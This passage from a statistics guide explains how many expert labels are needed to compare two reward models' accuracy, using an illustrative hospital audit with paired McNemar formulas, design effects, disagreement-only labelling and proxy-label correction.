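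Three seeds are very few for a bootstrap because, like three prompts, they allow only ten different resamples. Lin and colleagues point out that the number of independent training runs is still three, and more test pairs cannot make up for this. In a small expert audit, however, the choice of seed may add less uncertainty than the limited number of labels. If each of the hospital's two reward models came from a method whose accuracy varied by 0.3 points between seeds, the standard error of A's lead would rise only from 3.24 to about 3.27 points. Accuracy might vary more between seeds on specialist medical pairs than on Lin and colleagues' test pairs, which came from the same collections as the training data. Finding out requires training each method with several seeds and running all the resulting models on the pairs the physicians have already labelled, which takes computing time but no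 more expert labels.

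## How many expert labels a comparison needs

With 300 pairs from 100 prompts, the hospital had only about a one in three chance of detecting a true 5-point difference between its two reward models. It could have calculated this with a power analysis before the physicians labeled any pairs. A power analysis is a way to calculate how many labels give a good chance of detecting the smallest difference that matters, or how small a difference a fixed number of labels has a good chance of detecting.

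### The paired sample-size formula

Suppose A is truly more accurate than B by $\delta$, and the two models disagree on a share $\psi$ of all pairs. If the models were equally accurate, the paired difference would have variance $\psi$, so the approximate McNemar test calls A's lead significant when it exceeds $z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{\psi/n}$. With a true lead of $\delta$, the variance is $\psi - \delta^2$, and the observed lead varies around $\delta$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{(\psi - \delta^2)/n}$. For 80% power, 80% of observed leads must exceed the threshold, so the threshold must lie $z_\beta = 0.84$ standard errors below $\delta$:

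$$z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{\frac{\psi}{n}} = \delta - z_\beta\sqrt{\frac{\psi - \delta^2}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of labelled pairs:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{\psi} + z_\beta\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The significance level $\alpha$ is the false-positive risk the auditor accepts, usually 5%, which makes $z_{\alpha/2}$ 1.96. The risk of missing a true difference of $\delta$ is $\beta$, usually 20%. Cutting $\beta$ to 10% raises $z_\beta$ from 0.84 to 1.28, so the comparison needs about a third more labels.

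The minimum detectable difference, $\delta$, should be the smallest difference that would change the decision the audit informs. If the hospital would pay A's higher running costs only for at least 5 points of extra accuracy, $\delta$ is 5 points.

The last input is the discordance rate, $\psi$. Since $\delta^2$ is usually tiny next to $\psi$, the formula is close to $n \approx 7.85\,\psi/\delta^2$. Doubling the discordance rate therefore doubles the number of labels, and halving the difference quadruples it. These are the labels needed for 80% power at the 5% level, if all pairs are independent:

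| Discordance rate | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 979 | 434 | 155 | impossible |
| 10% | 1,960 | 870 | 312 | 77 |
| 20% | 3,923 | 1,742 | 626 | 155 |
| 30% | 5,885 | 2,614 | 940 | 234 |
| 40% | 7,847 | 3,487 | 1,254 | 312 |

One cell is impossible because two models that disagree on 5% of pairs cannot differ by 10 points in accuracy. The lead, $\delta$, is the share of pairs on which only A is right minus the share on which only B is right, so it cannot exceed their sum, $\psi$. Where $\delta$ equals $\psi$, the better model is right in every disagreement.

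The hospital's models disagree on 20% of pairs, so the hospital needs 626 independent labels to detect a 5-point difference. The usual formula for separate samples requires roughly 1,160 labels for each model to distinguish accuracies of 78% and 73%. An auditor who applied that formula to a paired audit would collect almost twice as many labelled pairs as needed.

The package described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) can make this mistake easy, because its function for calculating power uses the formula for separate samples by default. A simulation option lets the two models share difficult items, but Chandrahas advises treating its correlation setting as only indicative.

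Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns of the opposite error, which makes the sample too small. Some people multiply the sample size for separate samples by $1 - r$, where $r$ is the correlation between the models' results. This works only if the original sample size accounts for the variance of both models' scores. In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, 80% power requires 1,028 pairs. Accounting for only one model's variance gives 515 pairs, which reduces the power to about 51%.

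### Measuring disagreement before paying any experts

An auditor can estimate the discordance rate of two trained reward models without expert labels, by running both on a few thousand pairs and counting how often they prefer different responses. If the expert must choose one response from each pair, exactly one model will agree with the expert whenever the models disagree, so every disagreement is a discordant pair.

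Suppose the hospital runs A and B on 2,000 unlabelled pairs from separate prompts, and they disagree on 400. The 95% interval for the discordance rate is about 18% to 22%, so detecting a 5-point difference would take between about 570 and 680 labels. More unlabelled pairs would narrow this range at almost no cost.

The unlabelled pairs have to come from the same population as the audit. A set of easy pairs would produce few disagreements and make the audit too small. If experts can call a pair a tie, disagreements no longer match discordant pairs exactly. If the auditor drops ties, the discordance rate among the remaining pairs may be lower, since models probably disagree more often on close calls. The auditor should then request enough pairs to leave the planned number after removing ties.

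Without this measurement, the plausible range is very wide. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives bounds for two medical tests on the same patients, which apply equally to two reward models on the same pairs:

$$|p_A - p_B| \le \psi \le p_A + p_B - 2p_A p_B$$

The upper end of the range is the discordance rate when the models' errors are unrelated. For accuracies of 78% and 73%, the range is 5% to 37%, which corresponds to sample sizes of 155 to about 1,160. The larger figure matches the formula for separate samples, because pairing doesn't reduce the sample size needed when errors are unrelated. The discordance rate can exceed the upper end of this range if the models tend to fail on different pairs.

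Some researchers guess an even higher discordance rate. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi, uses the paired formula above but sets the discordance rate to the sum of the two tools' error rates, which assumes the tools never miss the same patient. For reward models with error rates of 22% and 27%, the same assumption would give a discordance rate of 49% and a planned sample of more than 1,500 labels.

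When one of the models is not yet finished, earlier data can still help estimate how many labels the comparison needs. Card and colleagues compared validation and test results for 144 language models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The rate at which two models agreed on the validation set had a correlation above 0.99 with their rate on the test set. The researchers also used the validation results to pick out 19 submissions that should have had at least 80% power to show an improvement on the test set. Of these, 14 (74%) showed a significant improvement, about as many as expected. The method assumes that the validation and test data come from the same source and that nobody has tuned a model heavily to the validation set.

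### What a fixed budget can detect

Often the number of labels is fixed because only three physicians have agreed to help, each for one afternoon. The auditor can then solve the same formula for $\delta$. To a close approximation,

$$\delta \approx 2.80\sqrt{\frac{\psi}{n}}$$

The full formula gives these minimum detectable differences, in percentage points:

| Discordance rate | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 500 labels |
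|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 10% | none | 8.8 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 17.3 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 21.2 | 15.2 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| 40% | 24.5 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 7.9 |

"None" means that the audit would have less than 80% power to detect even the largest possible difference. At a discordance rate of 20%, an audit with 50 labels can reliably detect only leads of about 17 points or more. A lead that large is unlikely between two good reward models, so an audit of this size is a poor way to choose between them, though it can still identify a very bad one.

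The table also shows why sample size alone is a poor guide to what an audit can detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about videos, describes the minimum detectable difference as a property of a particular comparison. One kind of change to the systems altered few answers, with discordance rates of 2.5% to 7.5%. With the same number of questions, a 3-point gain from such a change was therefore better evidence than a 3.5-point gain from another change that altered more answers.

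*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested ways of prompting AI judges, language models that choose between two responses much as a reward model does. It used 400 pairs with human labels and gives a single minimum detectable difference of about 4 to 5 points. But the reported comparisons had between 35 and 95 discordant pairs, so by the formula above, their minimum detectable differences ranged from 4.1 to 6.8 points. For GPT-4o, one prompting method was better than the baseline on 42 pairs and worse on 39, which is far from significant. With 81 discordant pairs, this comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 6.3 points or more, so it could easily have missed a gain of 5 points.

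Authors use "minimum detectable difference" in more than one sense. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), which compares AI agents on 60 tasks, reports 10 points because an exact McNemar test needs at least six discordant pairs in one direction to reach significance. Ten points is therefore the smallest observed difference that can be significant with 60 tasks. If the true difference were 10 points and every disagreement favoured the better agent, the chance of seeing six or more discordant pairs would be only 56%. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 13 points.

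### Allowing for several pairs per prompt

All the sample sizes so far assume independent pairs. When several pairs share a prompt, the auditor should multiply the sample size by the design effect, which is 1.6 for A's lead over B with three pairs per prompt. Detecting a 5-point lead then takes about 1,002 labels instead of 626, spread over 334 prompts.

The hospital collected 300 pairs. If those pairs were independent, the audit's minimum detectable difference would be 7.2 points, but the design effect raises it to 9.1. A's observed lead of 6 points is well below that, so it isn't surprising that the result fell just short of significance. If the true lead is 5 points, an audit of this size has a power of about 33%.

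The number of pairs per prompt changes the number of labels a lot and the physicians' time very little. At the same costs as before (8 minutes to read a case and 4 to judge a pair), these three designs all have 80% power for a 5-point lead:

| Pairs per prompt | Prompts | Labels | Physicians' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 626 | 626 | 125 hours |
| 2 | 407 | 814 | 109 hours |
| 3 | 334 | 1,002 | 111 hours |

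The original audit took about 33 hours. The hospital would have to spend more than three times as long, settle for detecting a larger difference, or use its labels more efficiently, for instance by labelling only discordant pairs. Mistakes by the experts shrink the measured difference between the models, so even more labels are needed.

A very small intraclass correlation can matter when the clusters are large. Kotawala compared language models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and treated each subject as a cluster. The median correlation was 0.001, but one comparison had a correlation of 0.036. With about 859 questions per subject, that gave a design effect of 31.5 and raised the number of questions needed to detect the observed 6.6-point gap from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains. This correction makes sense if the 14 subjects represent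 a wider range of subjects, but they should not count as clusters if the only question is which model is better on these 14.

### How this relates to Miller's formula

Miller gives a more general formula, which also covers partial credit and models that give different answers when run again:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

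Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' expected scores. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's score on the same question varies between runs, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs that the evaluator averages. If each reward model always returns the same verdict on a given question, both $\sigma^2$ terms are zero and $\omega^2$ is $\psi - \delta^2$. In that case, for a 5-point difference and a discordance rate of 20%, Miller's formula gives 621 labels and the McNemar version gives 626. The results differ slightly because only Miller's formula uses the variance under the true difference throughout.

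Miller's formula is a paired formula because $\omega^2$ subtracts the covariance between the models, although Kotawala describes it as one for separate samples. Kotawala's results are still useful for showing how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed. Across 40 comparisons between language models, the formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

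Miller's worked example sets the variance $\omega^2$ to 1/9 and asks for 80% power to detect a 3-point difference. This requires about 969 questions, which is why he advises that new tests have at least 1,000. The value 1/9 comes from an earlier example in which each model's scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Those assumptions give a variance of 1/12, which would reduce the requirement to about 727 questions. For right-or-wrong verdicts, a variance of 1/9 corresponds to a discordance rate of about 11%. Two reward models that disagree on 20% of pairs need 1,742 labels to detect the same 3-point difference. With 1,000 labels, a test could detect a difference of about 4 points between them.

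The extra terms are useful for reward models that write a judgment before giving a verdict, because their verdicts may change from run to run. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question from each model instead of using one cuts the minimum detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8. If a reward model's verdicts vary this much, rerunning it is far cheaper than hiring more experts.

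### Labels needed to show that one model is not much worse

A non-inferiority audit has to rule out a deficit as large as the margin $m$. If the two models are equally accurate, $m$ replaces $\delta$, and the number of labels needed is about $7.85\,\psi/m^2$. The hospital would accept B if it were less than 3 points worse than A. At a discordance rate of 20%, showing this with 80% power takes about 1,745 labels if B is as accurate as A. If B is truly 1 point worse, it is only 2 points from the margin, and the number rises to about 3,900. A cheaper version of A that is equally accurate and disagrees with A on only 4% of pairs needs about 350 labels.

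*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses a similar formula for equivalence tests on compressed models, which are smaller versions that take less compute to run. A main point of the paper is that the required number of items depends on how often the two models disagree, not on how hard the benchmark is. However, its formula uses $z_\beta = 0.84$ for 80% power, assuming a true difference of zero. An equivalence claim needs two one-sided tests to succeed, and with 0.84 each has a 20% chance of failing. They cannot both fail in the same sample here, so the chance that one fails is 40% and the power is only 60%. The correct constant for 80% power is 1.28. For a margin of 3 points and a discordance rate of 20%, this raises the number of labels from 1,374 to about 1,900.

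### When no formula fits

Real audits often depart from the assumptions behind these formulas. Prompts may have different numbers of pairs, ties may get half credit, or there may be too few prompts for the usual clustered test. Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation:

1. Choose a sample size, a true difference, and whatever else is needed to generate realistic data, such as the discordance rate and how much the models' accuracies vary between prompts.
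2. Generate an artificial data set from these assumptions.
3. Run the planned test on it, and record whether the result is significant and in the right direction.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of successes is the power.

With 1,000 repetitions, the standard error of an estimated power of 80% is about 1.3 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.4. The auditor should try several plausible sets of assumptions, because the estimate's accuracy depends on them.

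Card and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a test of 500 items, on which a new model and an old one agree 90% of the time. The new model alone is right on 6% of items and the old one alone on 4%, so the new model is 2 points more accurate. In their simulation, McNemar's test had a power of about 25% with 500 items and nearly 80% with 2,000, which agrees with the 1,960 in the table above.

Kotawala checked the formula on real results from three pairs of language models, with gaps of 6.3 to 10.1 points, by drawing 1,000 random samples of the recommended size for each pair. McNemar's test detected the gap in 79.6% to 82.7% of samples. The samples came from the same data that supplied the gap and the correlation, so this shows only that the formula works when evaluators enter the right values for both.

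### What Card and colleagues found in 2020

Card and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to GLUE, then a popular collection of language-understanding tests. They used the agreement between ten strong models to predict how often a new model would agree with the best existing one, then calculated the minimum detectable difference from that prediction. For WNLI, a GLUE test with 147 items, the difference was 5.3 points. The best model already scored 94.5%, so a new one would have had to be almost perfect to have an 80% chance of a significant improvement.

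Two much larger tests were also too small to detect the gains researchers typically claimed on them. MRPC had 1,725 items and a minimum detectable difference of 1.6 points, but papers claiming progress on it reported an average gain of 0.6 points. SST-2 had 1,821 items and a minimum detectable difference of 1.0 point, and the average reported gain was also 0.6 points. Tests with 3,000 or more items generally had enough power to detect the claimed gains. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of 57 claimed improvements in 14 papers came from comparisons with adequate power.

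They also surveyed experiments from a 2019 conference that used human ratings. About 69% of these used 100 or fewer items. The most common design had three raters and 100 items, and under typical assumptions it could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models in these studies are obsolete, but many expert audits of reward models are no larger than these studies were.

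### Why significant results from small audits are too large

An underpowered audit usually misses a true difference and, like the survey of 25 people described earlier, tends to exaggerate any that it finds. In the hospital's audit, with its design effect of 1.6, a lead has to be at least 6.4 points to be significant. If A's true lead is 5 points, every significant result in A's favour therefore overstates it. The normal approximation gives these results for the hospital's design:

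| True lead | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant lead | Significant results favouring the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9% | 7.9 points | 5% |
| 5 points | 33% | 8.5 points | under 0.1% |
| 10 points | 87% | 10.8 points | under 0.1% |

The average significant lead in this audit is about 8 points whether the true lead is 2 or 5, so the size of a significant lead is weak evidence of which is true. When the true lead is 2 points, the average significant result is about four times the true lead, and one in twenty significant results favours the less accurate model. In an example from Card and colleagues, significant results exaggerated the 2-point difference by an average factor of 1.9 with 500 items and 1.1 with 2,000.

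This affects people who read about audits as well as those who run them. If developers publish only statistically significant leads, the published leads will be too large even when every calculation is correct. A hospital that pays for a more expensive reward model because of a reported 8-point lead may get an actual lead of only 2 or 3 points.

### Planning on an observed difference

Auditors often run a small pilot and use the observed difference as $\delta$. Suppose the true lead is 5 points, the discordance rate is 20%, and the pilot has 50 independent pairs. The estimated lead has a standard error of 6.3 points, so the pilot will show a lead of 10 points or more about a quarter of the time. An auditor who plans on 10 points will collect 155 labels, which give only 28% power to detect the true 5-point lead. Auditors are also likely to run a larger study only if the pilot looks promising,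 which makes the overestimate of the lead worse.

A pilot is still useful for estimating how long labelling takes, how often experts report ties, and roughly how correlated pairs from the same prompt are. The difference to plan for should still be based on the decision. If the budget can't cover the resulting number of labels, it's better to know that before the audit than to run it on an optimistic guess.

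A related mistake is to calculate power after the audit from the difference it found. The hospital might do this to find out whether its non-significant result was due to a small sample. With the clustered standard error, A's observed lead has a $z$ of 1.85, which gives an "observed power" of about 46%. But this figure adds nothing to the p-value of 0.06. Any result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, and less significant results have less, so the calculation will always make a non-significant audit look underpowered. The confidence interval for A's lead, −0.4 to 12.4 points, is much more informative because it shows which differences the audit has not ruled out.

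Kotawala proposes a diagnostic that also starts from the observed gap. It divides the number of items in a test by the number needed to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single comparison this ratio only restates the p-value, and does not use it to decide whether a ranking is true. The ratio can show readers how large a test would need to be, but it is a poor basis for planning the next audit because the error in the observed gap carries over to it.

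### When the models rarely disagree

The sample-size formula relies on a normal approximation, which can return impossible answers when there are few discordant pairs. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has only about 26 test items per language. It uses the short formula with a stricter 1% significance level and calculates that two systems that disagree on 25% of items would need a 34-point gap to be told apart. The gap cannot exceed 25 points, because the systems give the same result on all other items. *PolyRoute* rightly declines to rank systems within a language, but its table understates the problem. At that discordance rate, no possible gap could be detected with 80% power.

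Suppose an audit has 50 labels, the models disagree on 10% of pairs, and the better model is right every time they disagree. The exact McNemar test needs at least six disagreements to reach significance, and the audit will contain that many only 38% of the time. The mid-p version needs at least five, which happens 57% of the time.

The auditor can also work directly with the number of discordant pairs. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models treat groups fairly, calculates how unevenly the discordant pairs must split for the exact test to reach 80% power. About 30 pairs are enough if the true split is 75 to 25. With 15 pairs, the true split must be about 84 to 16, and with the hospital's 60, about 69 to 31. After seeing these calculations, the researchers raised one part of their protocol from 30 pairs to 50, but concluded that even 50 would detect only strong asymmetries.

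The exact test also needs more labels than the formula gives. For a true difference of 15 points, Fagerland and colleagues estimated that it needs 113 pairs on average for 80% power, compared with 103 for the approximate test. An auditor using the exact test should therefore allow about 10% more labels, or more if very few discordant pairs are expected.

The free program G\*Power can do the exact calculation, and *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains how to use it. The inputs are the share of discordant pairs and an odds ratio, which is the share of pairs on which only A is right divided by the share on which only B is right. For a 5-point lead and a discordance rate of 20%, those shares are 12.5% and 7.5%, so the odds ratio is 1.67. The calculation assumes independent pairs, so an audit with several pairs per prompt still needs the design effect or a simulation.

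## Getting more from a fixed number of expert labels

Reward models A and B prefer the same response on 80% of pairs, and the physicians' verdict on those pairs cannot change A's lead. If the hospital labels 626 random pairs to detect a 5-point lead, about 500 of them will therefore add nothing to the comparison. The hospital can identify these pairs before labeling by running both models.

### Labelling only the disagreements

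Let $\pi$ be the share of discordant pairs on which experts side with A. Only A is right on a share $\psi\pi$ of all pairs, and only B on a share $\psi(1-\pi)$, so A's lead is

$$\delta = \psi\pi - \psi(1-\pi) = \psi(2\pi - 1)$$

The discordance rate $\psi$ comes from unlabelled pairs, so the experts only have to settle $\pi$. If the models are equally accurate, $\pi$ is one half, and the test is whether a coin is fair. The same steps as for random pairs give the number of disagreements to label:

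$$n_d = \frac{\left(\tfrac{1}{2}z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}\right)^2}{\left(\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

At a discordance rate of 20%, a 5-point lead makes $2\pi - 1$ equal to 0.25, so experts side with A on 62.5% of disagreements. The formula then gives 123 labels instead of 626. (An exact binomial test needs about 130.) The saving is larger when the models disagree less often. For a 5-point lead and 80% power:

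| Discordance rate | Disagreements on which experts side with A | Labels on disagreements only | Labels on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 29 | 312 |
| 20% | 62.5% | 123 | 626 |
| 30% | 58.3% | 280 | 940 |
| 40% | 56.3% | 500 | 1,254 |

With a fixed budget of 100 labels and a discordance rate of 20%, the minimum detectable difference falls from 12.4 points to 5.5.

McNemar's test ignores concordant pairs anyway, so the exact and mid-p versions apply to these labels unchanged. To turn the result into a lead, the auditor multiplies by the discordance rate. Suppose the hospital draws 123 of the 400 disagreements in its pool of 2,000 unlabelled pairs, and the physicians side with A on 80 of them, or 65%. A's lead is $0.2 \times (2 \times 0.65 - 1)$, or 6 points, with variance

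$$\text{Var}(\hat\delta) \approx \frac{4\psi^2\pi(1-\pi)}{n_d} + \frac{(2\pi-1)^2\,\psi(1-\psi)}{N}$$

The second term accounts for uncertainty in the discordance rate, which the hospital estimated from $N = 2{,}000$ pairs, and adds almost nothing here. The standard error is 1.7 points and the interval runs from 2.6 to 9.4, which is narrower than the 1.0 to 11.0 from 300 independent random pairs. If physicians can call ties, $2\pi - 1$ becomes the share of disagreements on which they side with A minus the share on which they side with B.

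The 2,000 pairs came from separate prompts, so no design effect applies. A physician needs 12 minutes to read a new case and label one pair, so 123 labels take about 25 hours of physicians' time. Labeling the 626 random pairs would take 125 hours. The hospital's original audit took 33 hours.

Showing that one model is not much worse than another can reduce the number of labels needed even further. In the earlier example, a cheaper version of A disagreed with A on 4% of pairs, and showing that it was less than 3 points worse took labels on about 350 randomly chosen pairs. If it were 3 points worse, experts would side with A on 87.5% of the disagreements. If the two versions are equally accurate, labelling 12 disagreements gives an 80% chance of ruling out a deficit that large. It is ruled out if experts side with the cheaper version on at least five of the 12.

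Sometimes the auditor needs no labels. A lead cannot exceed the discordance rate, so two models that disagree on fewer than 3% of pairs cannot differ in accuracy by 3 points. If the cheaper version disagreed with A on 40 of 2,000 pairs, the upper limit of the Wilson interval for the discordance rate would be 2.7%, and the hospital could accept the cheaper version without consulting a physician.

### What these labels leave out

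Neither model's error rate can be estimated from labels on the disagreements alone. If physicians side with A on 65% of disagreements, A is right on those pairs, which are 13% of the total. Its overall accuracy could still be anything from 13% to 93%, depending on the 80% of pairs that nobody labelled. Both models might be poor, so a hospital that must also certify an error rate below 25% would learn very little about whether either model qualifies.

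The labels are also of limited use for a third reward model, C. With only two responses to choose from, any pair that divides the three models sets one against the other two. The comparison of A with B uses the pairs where A or B is alone, while comparing A with C needs the pairs where A or C is alone. The hospital can therefore reuse its labels for the pairs where A is alone, but it has to label a new sample of the pairs where C is alone and weight the two groups by how common they are. Scoring C only on the existing labels would miss every case in which C departs from a preference that A and B share.

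Disagreements may also be harder for experts to judge, because two good reward models probably disagree most often when the responses are close in quality. Physicians will take longer over such pairs and make more mistakes. If judging a disagreement took 8 minutes instead of 4, the 123 labels would take 33 hours, still about a quarter of the time for the random design. Mistakes matter more than the extra time because they pull $\pi$ towards one half, so some pairs may need verdicts from several experts.

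### Adding some pairs on which the models agree

An auditor who needs both a comparison and an error rate can label a random sample of disagreements and a second random sample of concordant pairs. Let $\gamma$ be the share of concordant pairs on which both models are right, and let $n_d$ and $n_c$ be the numbers of labels of each kind. A's estimated accuracy and its variance are

$$\hat p_A = \psi\hat\pi + (1-\psi)\hat\gamma, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat p_A) \approx \frac{\psi^2\pi(1-\pi)}{n_d} + \frac{(1-\psi)^2\gamma(1-\gamma)}{n_c}$$

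Statisticians call this a stratified design. Each labelled pair is weighted by the number of pairs it represents in the pool. If the hospital labels 100 of its 400 disagreements and 100 of its 1,600 concordant pairs, each labelled disagreement counts for 4 pairs and each labelled concordant pair for 16. Without these weights, the estimate of A's accuracy would be about 73% instead of 78%.

The table uses the rates from the invented audit, where A is right on 65% of disagreements and both models are right on 81% of concordant pairs. It shows standard errors for 200 independent labels:

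| Disagreements labelled | Concordant pairs labelled | Standard error of A's lead | Standard error of A's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 40 (random sample) | about 160 | 3.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 50 | 150 | 2.7 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 100 | 1.9 points | 3.3 points |
| 150 | 50 | 1.6 points | 4.5 points |
| 200 | 0 | 1.3 points | no estimate |

An even split is a good compromise. Compared with a random sample, it reduces the standard error of the lead by about 40% but raises the standard error of the accuracy by about 10%.

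These standard errors rely on the normal approximation, which is poor when either sample is small or nearly free of errors. The Beta method adapts easily to a weighted sum, which the Wilson formula does not cover. The auditor draws $\pi$ and $\gamma$, each from its own Beta distribution, calculates the accuracy, repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

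Stratifying can also help when there is only one reward model to check. Suppose A's scores are far apart on half of all pairs, where it is right 95% of the time, and close together on the other half, where it is right 61% of the time. Its overall accuracy is again 78%. The most efficient design allocates labels to each half in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes, so about 69% of the labels go to the close pairs. The variance of the accuracy estimate is then 27% lower than for a random sample of the same size. Labelling equal numbers in each half still reduces it by 17%, and the auditor doesn't have to guess the accuracies first.

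*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes more elaborate methods of this kind, called active testing. These methods use the labels collected so far to decide which to request next, often with the help of a second model trained to predict the outcomes. They suit a large pool with an expensive labeller. For an audit of a few hundred pairs, two or three groups fixed in advance are easier to explain and check.

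### Random disagreements or the largest ones

The idea of labelling where models disagree is older than reward models. In 2012, Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, worked out how to choose test items so that a comparison of two models has the most power. Their method draws each item $x$ with a chosen probability $q(x)$ instead of its natural probability $p(x)$, and corrects for this with weights:

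$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on item $i$, which for a right-or-wrong verdict is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. An item five times as likely to enter the sample gets a fifth of the weight. Sawade and colleagues proved that the best $q$ gives higher probability to items on which the two losses are likely to differ. With right-or-wrong verdicts and no prior idea of what the expert will say, the method reduces to drawing at random from the items on which the models disagree, and the number of labels needed is multiplied by the discordance rate.

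In tests on a spam-filtering task and two numerical prediction tasks, with each evaluation repeated 5,000 times, the method needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than random sampling to identify the better of two models equally often. The simplified versions did almost as well as the full one. With 13 image-recognition models, the full method needed about 70% fewer labels, and drawing only examples on which the models disagreed was less accurate. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) later extended the method to every pair in a larger set of models and used it as a baseline for its own method.

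A second approach is to label the most extreme disagreements instead of a random sample of them. In *I Am Going MAD*, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared eleven image classifiers on 168,000 unlabelled photographs. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they picked the 30 photographs with the most different predictions, subject to some filters, and five graduate students labelled all 1,650. The resulting ranking of classifiers correlated well (0.89) with the ranking on ImageNet, a standard test set. But it placed a classifier with 73.4% accuracy on ImageNet above one with 77.4%, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the first performs better on hard photographs. They also warn that the method gives no absolute measure of performance and should only complement ordinary accuracy. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) applies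 the same approach to eight language models.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to reward models in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They ran ten reward models on responses to 1,000 prompts and selected the ten most disputed cases for each of the 45 pairs of models. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged these 450 cases, so the experiment does not show how experts would have judged them. The best reward model agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its cases. The worst, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, agreed on 24.9%, although it ranks much higher on *RewardBench 2*.

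Neither figure is an accuracy in the usual sense. The ten agreement rates average 49.9%, close to the 50% expected if each disputed case makes one model right and the other wrong. Each reward model took part in only 90 contests, drawn from a pool of 5,000, so it could lose all 90 and still be right nearly everywhere else. An auditor might well read a few dozen extreme disagreements to find out how a reward model fails, but $\delta = \psi(2\pi - 1)$ holds only if $\pi$ comes from a random sample of the disagreements. If A is right on 65% of all disagreements but only 40% of the most extreme ones, an audit of the extremes will wrongly favour the other model.

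The same problem affects DiffUse, a method for choosing between two text-generation models (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2024, *Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation*). DiffUse converts the two models' outputs for each prompt into vectors that represent their meaning, subtracts one vector from the other, groups similar differences into clusters and selects one example per cluster to be labeled. Most small differences fall into one large cluster, so the sample contains mainly large differences. In tests on 666 pairs of language models, the method needed up to 75% fewer labels than random sampling to choose the better model. The labels came from automatic comparisons with reference answers because no large enough set of human judgments was available.

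DiffUse overestimates the winner's lead, especially when there are few labels. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues explain that this is also why it picks the winner more often, since an estimate biased towards the better model rarely has the wrong sign. They acknowledge that the method offers no statistical guarantee for any single comparison. An auditor who has to report an interval is better off labelling randomly chosen disagreements.

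When the goal is to find the best model on a fixed pool rather than in a wider population, a labelling budget can be too small for any method. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) calculates, before any labelling, a minimum number of labels needed to identify that model with certainty, however the labels are chosen. If two reward models disagree on 400 items in the pool, model A is certain to be the more accurate on that pool only after experts have sided with it 201 times, so at least 201 labels are needed. The 123 labels above are enough for a different claim, which allows a 5% chance of a false positive.

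### Correcting cheap labels with expert ones

A proxy label comes from a non-expert or an AI judge. The hospital could have an AI judge label 5,000 more pairs overnight, but adding pairs would not remove the judge's errors. Suppose that where A and B disagree, physicians would side with each equally often. Suppose also that the AI judge gets 20% of these pairs wrong, always in A's favour, perhaps because the judge and A are both biased towards long answers. The judge would then side with A on 70% of disagreements. With a discordance rate of 20%, that would give A a false lead of 8 points, which would be highly statistically significant with thousands of pairs.

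Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a judge's biases cancel when it rates the same model before and after a change, provided the biases are the same both times. This does not hold for two separately built reward models, because a judge can share one model's biases and not the other's.

Prediction-powered inference uses proxy labels without trusting them. Experts label a random subset of the pairs, the proxy labels everything, and the auditor uses the subset to measure how far off the proxy is. Let $Y$ be 1 if the reward model agrees with the expert and $F$ be 1 if it agrees with the proxy. With $n$ expert-labelled pairs and $N$ further pairs that only the proxy has labelled, the estimate is

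$$\hat p = \bar Y_n + \lambda\left(\bar F_N - \bar F_n\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary accuracy on the expert-labelled pairs. The bracket is the difference between the proxy's accuracy figures on the other pairs and on the expert-labelled ones. If the proxy always overstates accuracy by 5 points, that bias cancels. The remaining difference is evidence of whether the experts happened to get an unusually easy or hard sample, and $\lambda$ sets how much this difference changes the estimate.

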